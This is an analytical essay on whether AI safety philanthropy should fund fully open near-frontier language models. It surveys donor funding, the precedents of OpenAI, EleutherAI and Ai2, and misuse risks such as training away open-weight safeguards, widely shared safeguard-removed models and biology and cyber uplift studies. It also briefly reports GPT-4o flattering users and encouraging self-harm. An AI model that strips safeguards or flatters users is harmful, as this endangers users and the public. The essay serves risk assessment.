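# Should AI safety donors fund open models near the frontier? The risk of spreading dangerous capabilities and training know-how

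## What would safety donors be paying for?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots, coding assistants and research agents are all built on that ability. The most capable models belong to a few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access and keep the models on servers they control. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release their models for anyone to download. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from such systems, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their developers' intentions. Philanthropy provides much of the field's funding, and a safety donor is a foundation or person who gives mainly to reduce risks from advanced AI.

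An AI safety donor could pay to train a language model close to the best available and then publish everything about it. Researchers outside the big companies would get a strong model whose inner workings they could study. Everyone else would get it too, including people who want help with an attack and laboratories that want to learn how to build their own.

### How a model is made

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and computer code, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The error on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the error is close to zero when that probability is high and large when it is low. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside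 the model to reduce the error. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of science because they all help it predict the next token.

Those numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and train it further on any material they like.

A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers fix this with post-training. They typically train the model on written examples of good answers first, then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, human raters, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests) score them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During post-training, developers also do most of their work on teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests.

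A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Researchers can compare a series of checkpoints to work out when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared and what data the model had just been trained on.

The training recipe is the written instructions and code for training a model: which data to use, in what proportions and order, how to filter them, the size and shape of the network, and the settings for each stage. Training know-how includes the recipe, the results of failed experiments, and the tacit skill of people who have kept a large training run going for weeks.

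Developers differ in how much of this they publish.

| | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | No, or only a description | Yes |
| Training code and recipe | No | In part, often in a technical report | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Example | Anthropic's Claude | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Ai2's Olmo |

The last column follows *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) by Ai2, the American nonprofit institute behind the Olmo models, which lists the data, code, methods, checkpoints, evaluations and documentation that Ai2 publishes in addition to weights. This material allows studies that can't be done with weights alone. For example, researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model's progress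 look larger than it is.

Few models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Ai2 and a Swiss public consortium are exceptions outside that group. The consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

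### A model can spread, and so can the ability to make one

"Near-frontier" means within roughly a year of the most capable models, open or closed. By Mozilla's figures, the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a donor-funded model could count as near-frontier and still be weaker than several models that anyone can already download.

Capability diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from its first developers to others. It covers two processes that work quite differently.

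One risk is the spread of a usable model. Weights are quick to copy, and nobody can recall the copies. Someone who downloads them needs hardware, owned or rented, but doesn't need to know how to train a model from scratch. They get that model's capabilities, plus whatever they can add with some further training.

The ability to make a model spreads more slowly, and to fewer people, than the model itself. A training recipe is of little use to a lone criminal without thousands of chips, but it could be very useful to a company or state programme that has the chips and lacks the experience. A team that learns why a certain data mix worked can also apply the lesson to a larger training run, which could produce a more capable model than the one released. Publishing weights alone mostly spreads the model, while a fully open release, the kind safety donors would be funding, also spreads some of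 the ability to make the next one.

### Why the question comes up now

Until recently a near-frontier training run was out of reach for philanthropy of this sort. The stock of two AI companies may change that.

The most widely circulated estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) did what she called napkin math on three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held 26% of the company, or about $220 billion at the valuation of the time. Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a share she put at $90 billion. Gifts by Anthropic employees, which the company matches, came to perhaps $60 billion. The three pools total $370 billion, which would provide $37 billion a year if the owners spent a tenth of it annually.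 With doubled valuations and a 15% payout, she got close to $100 billion a year.

Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. In an interview in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he spoke of "$40-ish billion dollars a year" if both companies went public and donors spent at the 10% rate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out that Berger was restating Ransohoff's model, so his figure is not an independent forecast.

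Of the two listings, only Anthropic's had happened by the start of December 2026. The company sold shares at $83 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, closing that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. At a share price near $95, TechCrunch estimates reported in UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* value that fund at about $80 billion, employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion.

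OpenAI has not gone public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company had cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected.

Updating Ransohoff's total with these newer figures and adding the new fund raises it to roughly $590 billion, or $59 billion a year at her rate of spending. I would not rely on the exact number, but it is clear enough that the total has grown.

 

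More than half of the total, about $325 billion, is the OpenAI Foundation's stake, valued at a price investors have not yet agreed to pay and on the assumption that the foundation still owns 26%.

The Anthropic part is more certain, but little of it is cash. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares had already fallen below the offer price by 24 November, and that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell and the founders up to 365, although employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. Large gifts are therefore more likely from spring 2027 than before then.

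The OpenAI Foundation has promised much less than its stake is worth. According to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, it committed $25 billion in October 2025, with no time frame, and pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the following year.

These figures cover philanthropy of every kind. AI safety will compete with global health, animal welfare and medical research for the money, and nobody knows what share it will get. TechCrunch's interviews, as reported by UA.News, suggest that Anthropic money will probably go to safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. Even a small share would be large by the field's standards. Five per cent of $40 billion is $2 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving expects to spend on all its causes in 2026, and about half of Coefficient Giving's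 spending goes to global health.

### Why training compute could absorb the money

Giving away billions well is difficult. Ransohoff thinks the world is "orders of magnitude off" from having enough good organisations to absorb the money that is coming. Coefficient granted about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Spending $1 billion would take about 27 grants of that size. Each would need a capable team to receive it, and the field has few available.

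Donors spending at this scale can rent more compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run models, without first founding an institution. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, estimates that leading in open models takes several clusters of more than 10,000 H100-level chips each. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration, one cluster of 10,000 costs about $175 million a year and five cost nearly $900 million. Salaries, data and failed runs would add to that.

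That would buy a place near the open frontier, but matching the closed companies would cost far more. The largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic alone owes $69.8 billion within twelve months on its purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. That is more than the whole $40 billion a year in Berger's projection.

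A run also needs skilled staff, and money may not be enough to keep them. The Living Library's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that companies have hired staff away from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that does open AI research, at three or four times their pay. The fact that a purchase can absorb a billion dollars is also no evidence that it would do that much good, and it is far from certain that safety researchers want this much compute. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* guesses that compute for safety research could absorb about $100 million a year, and notes that researchers outside the laboratories do not seem to feel very short of it. Those inside say they get a lot of value from having plenty, so the outsiders may not have imagined what they would do with more.

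### No such run seems to exist yet

As of December 2026, no safety donor appears to have paid for a fully open training run near the frontier, though an unannounced grant is possible. EleutherAI comes closest because Open Philanthropy was one of its funders, but the group does not want to join the race to build ever-larger models. Ai2 trains fully open models as an open science project. The OpenAI Foundation does not list open-model training among its three initial programmes, which are life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy.

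The debate is therefore about possible future projects, and its arguments come from the wider dispute over open models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to scientists having to join one of a handful of secretive laboratories to work at the frontier, and writes that "Safety is error correction". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers, with openness depending on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Both positions apply fairly directly to donor-funded training runs, though neither is a judgment on them.

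The case for funding such a run is that independent researchers need a strong model's training data and checkpoints to properly study how training shaped its behavior, and companies seldom publish either. A donor with no product to sell could publish both and choose the data and experiments to suit safety research. Since comparable open-weight models already exist, one more would give malicious users little they could not get elsewhere.

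The case against funding these models is that nobody can withdraw published weights, and anyone who downloads them can try to train the safeguards away. The data, code and training recipe would also help other developers build strong models, including developers who care little about safety. Several open models of similar strength may already be available, but funding a better-documented one could still speed up the spread of dangerous capabilities and training know-how.

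## What happened when donors paid for open models before?

Donors have helped pay for open AI development at OpenAI, EleutherAI and Ai2. These are the closest precedents available to a safety donor, but none closely matches a fully open training run near today's frontier, and only some of the money came from people trying to reduce risks from AI.

### OpenAI gave up openness as its costs rose

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. Its backers, who included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, but the nonprofit received much less. In a later account of its dealings with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit raised under $45 million from him and over $90 million from other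 donors.

OpenAI's founders thought that spreading AI widely would make it safer. When a journalist asked whether this would empower villains, Altman answered that many AIs in many hands could stop the occasional bad actor, but nobody could stop a villain who had the only powerful one.

Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander objected at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined a race between a careful developer, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and a careless one, who wants only to finish first. Testing takes time, so the careless developer wins if they start level. The careful one can win only if the best researchers join him and put him well ahead. If he then publishes what they discover, the careless developer can download it, skip the testing and run the system first. Alexander concluded that under full openness, the most careless person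 in the world determines how soon an AI is run.

His argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak to superhuman AI too quick for anyone to react. He granted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would stop any one group from gaining too much power. Progress since 2015 has come through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, so the jump he feared has not happened. The point about careless developers applies even without a jump, as long as a careful developer is ahead and publishes its work.

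In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness, with many people afraid of leaving the most advanced AI to a few. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good and the long-term effects complicated. He worried that open code and open science could make the race closer just as advanced AI arrived, so that a developer who paused for safety would lose.

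Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, its leaders privately accepted part of the objection and already regarded openness as temporary. A correspondent had sent Musk Alexander's essay, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered it in an email that TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* dates to 2 January 2016. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. In the fuller text printed by VentureBeat, he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

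In the clearest case of safety money, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended in March 2017 that OpenAI receive $30 million over three years. That is a little over a fifth of the roughly $135 million OpenAI says its nonprofit raised. As part of the grant, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on OpenAI's board and would oversee its safety and governance work with another director.

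Open Philanthropy made the grant to gain influence over OpenAI. It thought AI that would transform society might arrive within 20 years, and saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations best placed to build it. From inside OpenAI, Karnofsky could argue for safety research and for planning ahead on policy. Open Philanthropy was not endorsing openness, and had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly because institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. It made the grant after OpenAI's public statements had moved closer to its view. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

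Hoffman (2017), however, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mainly getting the approval of a respected safety funder, and counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. Another essay from the time, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, complained that OpenAI's published results made it easier to start more competitors, some of which might care less about safety.

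OpenAI withheld a model for safety reasons for the first time in February 2019. It released only the smallest of four sizes of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to mass-produce misleading text. It released the others in May, August and November while watching for misuse, and said in November that it had found no strong evidence of any. By then two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published their own model of the same size as the largest, so the delay did not keep the capability scarce for long. GPT-2 was also too weak for its safe release to be much evidence about the risks of releasing models that can find software vulnerabilities.

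OpenAI stopped releasing its models openly more because it needed money than because it feared misuse. In early 2017 its leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Musk withheld funding during a dispute over who would control a for-profit arm, and left in February 2018. OpenAI set up its "capped-profit" arm in 2019. A year later it sold access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, without releasing the weights.

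OpenAI's open work spread to other developers, who trained chatbots with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI published in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei also left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, so part of the money that safety donors may soon spend comes from a company started by former staff of a donor-funded project.

It is hard to blame openness for whatever acceleration OpenAI caused, because ChatGPT, the product that set off the commercial race, ran on a model whose weights OpenAI never released. Early donors helped start OpenAI, and the promise of openness helped it hire. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), nine of the ten researchers co-founder Greg Brockman first approached accepted jobs at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid. Open Philanthropy's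 grant came when OpenAI was more than a year old, so it contributed less to that start than critics sometimes imply.

### EleutherAI copied the frontier and then stopped chasing it

EleutherAI began in 2020 with volunteers who met on the chat service Discord and were angry that OpenAI had kept GPT-3 closed. They set out to build an open alternative. Stella Biderman, one of the volunteers, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she did not want developers "to control who can do what studies".

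In 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and then GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion. EleutherAI also published the Pile, the collection of text it used to train both models. Volunteers did the work, Google lent them its AI chips through a programme for researchers, and no safety foundation paid for the training runs.

Foundation funding came later, when EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit in early 2023 with backing from Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network (the philanthropy of eBay's founder) and the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. That year it released Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order, and published many checkpoints for each. EleutherAI designed Pythia for studying how models learn, and it was well behind frontier models such as GPT-4, which came out the same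 year.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* calls Pythia one of the most widely used model families of its kind, particularly for studying how models memorise text and acquire abilities. GPT-J had already become a common subject for interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

Companies used the models as well. Databricks, which sells data software, built its first Dolly chatbot on GPT-J and its second on Pythia, and NovelAI sold a story-writing service that ran on a version of GPT-J. The makers of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to fraudsters in 2023, reportedly built it on GPT-J too. Meta trained its first Llama model, which was much stronger than any that EleutherAI trained, partly on data from the Pile, though Meta could have assembled similar data itself.

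By 2025 EleutherAI had given up building the largest open models. Biderman said this was because others with much bigger budgets were doing it. EleutherAI's own budget was under $3 million a year. It had recently declined a well-known venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if it dropped its charitable status. Even so, OpenAI's conversion had made foundations wary, and they asked Biderman how they could know that she wouldn't "pull an OpenAI".

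Very little of this counts as safety donors speeding up AI. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the two models with the most commercial use before ChatGPT, came out before the foundation grants. The grants went to a group that was shifting from training larger models to studying existing ones.

### Ai2 published everything and lost much of its team

Ai2 comes closest to what a safety donor might fund, because it publishes the whole training process, but its funders give for reasons other than safety. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 to advance AI for the common good. Its largest supporter is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions.

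In August 2025, Ai2 announced a much larger project, OMAI, with $75 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic science, and $77 million from Nvidia (Ai2, 2025). Over five years, Ai2 and four partner universities are to build fully open models for scientific research. The NSF's stated aims are scientific discovery and American leadership. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in more people training models, because it makes most of the chips used to train AI, including the ones this project runs on.

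The first Olmo came out in early 2024. A training run at 70 billion parameters failed around the same time, and the team's work on making training more stable contributed to Olmo 2. The team considered the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 competitive with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, with up to 32 billion parameters.

These models were always some way behind the best. Ai2's interim chief executive Peter Clark said in a May 2026 interview that they show "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". Nathan Lambert, who led much of Olmo's post-training, disagrees. He writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the team made two of the model's post-training recipes partly by distillation, meaning training on the answers of stronger models, both open and closed. When he left Ai2 in 2026, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that Olmo was obviously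 far from the frontier, even compared with models of the same size. Lambert's account is more convincing because he had an incentive to overstate the quality of his own work.

Lambert attributes the models' large influence partly to their usefulness to other researchers, and he calls Ai2's best work "research infrastructure". An open recipe lets people elsewhere change one step of the training and see what happens, so they can study far more questions than Ai2's staff could alone. At one leading university, he met many graduate students who were building on Olmo. He also credits writing and relationships, because work often has almost no value if nobody hears about it.

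Companies found uses for Olmo too. Google Cloud has offered it to customers since 2025. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch to test the company's own chips and software. They chose it because Ai2 had published everything they needed to check their results. This is good evidence that the recipe works for outsiders, but little evidence that it advanced Google's own model development, because Google already knows how to train far stronger models.

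Ai2's leadership began to break up in March 2026, when chief executive Ali Farhadi announced that he was leaving because he wanted to do research at the largest scale. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that such work is very hard to do inside a nonprofit. GeekWire also paraphrased him as saying that the board had to weigh whether trying to keep pace was the best use of philanthropic money. Hilf knew what the work cost, but as board chair he also had reason to present the departure as unavoidable.

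GeekWire reported that at least ten people from Ai2 then joined Microsoft, including Farhadi, research leader Hanna Hajishirzi and the core of the Olmo team. They joined its Superintelligence team, where they work on the company's main models and on post-training. People familiar with the departures also pointed to the decision by Ai2's main backer to stop giving it an annual budget and fund individual proposals instead.

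Microsoft could already use the recipes these people had published. By hiring them, it also got their judgment about which experiments to run and what to do when a run goes wrong, and Ai2 lost much of that judgment. A safety donor who pays to build a skilled training team should expect to lose some of its members to companies in the same way, unless the donor can match company salaries. Microsoft's net gain may be small, since it would probably have hired other good researchers otherwise, but Ai2's loss is clearer. Lambert, who did not join them and still works on open models, thinks fully open post-training is about as far behind as it has ever been and is falling further back.

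### What Ai2 now says about large runs

Ai2's later statements are mixed on whether it has given up on scale, as Hilf's remarks might suggest. Ai2's *Open by design* (May 2026) says the institute's new OMAI cluster puts effective use and sharing ahead of "raw scale". But in the same article, Iz Beltagy, who had returned to lead research on Olmo, names "scaled pretraining" among the team's plans.

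In October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presented software designed to train models in the trillion-parameter range, and called it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. The software trains mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks, only a few of which work on any given token. A trillion-parameter model of this kind therefore costs much less to train than its size suggests. Ai2 evidently still wants to train larger models, but this software is far from a funded plan to train one with a trillion parameters.

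Ai2's next release, on 30 November 2026, was Olmicro, a family of five small, fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 presents it as a modern replacement for Pythia, whose largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

Olmicro also shows that useful openness can be cheap. Ai2 trained the smallest model in about a day on eight chips, and the largest in about a week on 128. The larger run used roughly 21,500 chip-hours, which would cost a little over $100,000 at an illustrative $5 an hour. Experiments cost more than the final run, and Ai2 estimates that in some cases they take up 82% of a training effort. At that rate, the whole effort behind the largest model would cost about $600,000 in computing. Five large clusters would cost nearly $900 million a year at the earlier illustrative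 price, more than a thousand times as much.

Donors can fund checkpoints and open data for a model this size without funding dangerous capabilities, though some safety experiments still need a frontier model.

### What the cases can show about acceleration

Whether the donations sped AI up depends on when others would have reached the same results without them, and we can't observe that in any of these cases. OpenAI built GPT-2 and its successors on the transformer, a network design that Google published in 2017, and the large companies had their own reasons to scale it up.

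Open projects that trailed the frontier, such as EleutherAI's and Ai2's, probably did little to advance the most capable models. Much of the knowledge was flowing from the frontier to them, since EleutherAI was imitating GPT-3 and Ai2 trained Olmo partly on the outputs of stronger models. Lambert's team at Ai2 did coin the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in late 2024, for training a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. But in September of that year OpenAI had already released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Lambert admits that Ai2 was too slow to react to such models even though it had been doing something similar. These projects may have helped developers who were further behind, but records of who used the models are too patchy to tell how much.

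We can't assume the same would be true of a training run near the frontier, because the leading companies' closest followers could learn more from a stronger model with a full recipe than from Pythia or Olmo. GPT-2 is the best precedent for releasing a model close to the state of the art, but it is seven years old, and OpenAI did not publish its training data.

Safety donors have an even shorter record of funding open models. Their clearest contributions were the OpenAI grant, which a funder made partly because OpenAI was becoming less attached to openness, and later support for EleutherAI. Neither paid for an open model at the frontier. Musk is harder to classify because he worried publicly about AI risk while he was funding OpenAI. Counting him as a safety donor would raise safety donors' share of donations to OpenAI to more than half.

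The cases are much more alike on cost. At each organisation, donations eventually could not keep up with the cost of the largest training runs. OpenAI took investors' money and closed its models, EleutherAI stopped competing on size, and Ai2's board questioned trying to keep up while much of its team left for a company that could afford to. A donor could pay for a single near-frontier run, but keeping a model near the frontier means paying again every year or so, usually more each time. A team that has just trained a strong model will also have offers from companies that can pay for the next one.

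## How does a released model spread dangerous capabilities?

Publishing a model's weights leads to harm only if someone downloads the model, runs it, gets it to help with something its developer trained it to refuse, and then carries out an attack that works. People can fail at any of these steps, and a release makes some of them much easier while leaving others as hard as before.

### From download to attack

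Downloading is free, so the first obstacle is hardware. Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. That is far too much for a home graphics card, but it fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting that server costs $16 an hour. That price would deter people who are only curious, but a criminal group with a few thousand dollars could afford it.

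Anthropic and OpenAI can look for signs of misuse in their customers' requests and close accounts, but when people run their own copy of a model, nobody else sees what they ask it. A company that rents them servers can cut them off, but it would first have to find out what they were doing.

Some of the developer's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and anyone running the model can leave them out. Others are part of the weights, mainly the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

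Most users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because other people share versions with the safeguards already removed. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Sometimes there is little to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking ability of recent open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The models refused only occasionally, and the refusals did not stop the tests.

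Users can also adapt a model by training it on specialised material, or by writing software that lets it run commands and use other programs. This takes good material and some expertise, but again only one person has to do it before others can copy it. The best-documented harm from open models came from this kind of adaptation. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Offenders like them because they work offline, so nobody can moderate their use.

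Those offenders need little beyond the model and a computer, but other attacks demand much more. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A strong language model can replace some of the skill and knowledge and save some of the time, but it can't provide a laboratory or accomplices who keep quiet.

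Finally, the attack has to get past the defences. The target may have fixed the flaw the attacker was counting on, or a DNA supplier may refuse a suspicious order. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much using a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. A model can help a lot at one stage and still give almost no uplift overall if the attacker gets stuck at the next stage.

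### Nobody can take the weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say people download over 3 million times a month. If it had a similar problem, OpenAI could publish a better version and delete its own copy of the old one, but it could not stop people from using the copies they had already downloaded.

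The developer therefore has to judge, before release, what people will be able to do with the model for as long as anyone keeps a copy, but tests can only measure what it does with the methods available at the time.

Llama 3 405B shows how quickly a released model's capabilities can change. Meta released it two months before OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. In February 2025, a group of academics published s1, a set of just 1,000 questions with long worked solutions, and used it to turn an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model into a reasoning model. Anyone with a copy of Llama 3 405B, by then seven months old, could do the same to it very cheaply and without Meta's involvement.

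In 2025, Nvidia turned Llama models, including a smaller version of the 405B, into reasoning models. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes training them on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China. The team stressed the value of large numbers of high-quality examples, so 1,000 examples may not be enough to bring out a model's full reasoning ability.

A small amount of new training can improve a model this much because the model has already learned most of the relevant mathematics and science in pretraining. The compute and data used in pretraining may therefore be a better guide to a model's eventual danger than its test scores at release.

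The delay mattered little in this case because DeepSeek-R1 was also open and was cheaper to run. Newer open models usually surpass older ones before anyone finds a way to make the older ones dangerous. Older models would matter more if developers stopped releasing strong open models or began releasing safer ones (for example, by filtering hazardous documents out of the pretraining data), because an attacker could go back to a model released before the change.

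How long old weights stay dangerous also depends on the field. Companies patch their software, so a model good at breaking into 2026 systems should become less useful against well-maintained ones, although plenty of systems never get patched. Instructions for making a pathogen would be about as dangerous ten years later, unless vaccines or controls on materials had improved. The fact that a release can't be undone is therefore a bigger worry in biology than in hacking.

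### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether language models help untrained people with dangerous laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave them instructions or taught them to use the equipment.

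The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Participants with AI also usually got further before they stopped. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

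So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% succeeded without AI, the best guess is that about 9% would succeed with it, with a range from under 5% to nearly 16%. A very large effect looks unlikely, but the trial can't rule out either no effect or a doubling.

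The trial by Hong and colleagues is also weak evidence about later models. Participants did most of the work with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, they had caught up with nearly all the models in the trial by the end of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to exist yet.

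A real project would be harder than the trial in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project. But the trial may understate how much a model can help, because many participants were not very good at using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. It may also understate the help a model offers people with biology training, who are already closer to being dangerous and could notice a wrong answer and ask a better question.

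Language models' help to novices is much clearer in biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems that needed no laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

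Open models are already close to closed ones on laboratory knowledge. According to James Zhang, OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss-120b that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, its leading closed model at the time, on questions about practical lab knowledge and troubleshooting. Other open models did about as well. Another model at that level would give a would-be attacker few new facts, and the attacker would still need materials, equipment and practice. A new open model would matter more if it were clearly better at guiding someone through the physical work. Even a small boost to an attacker's ability could matter then, because a single successful attack might kill a great many people.

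Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). A developer who publishes weights can't rely on these safeguards.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, and a model can do much of the work itself. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses to find. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

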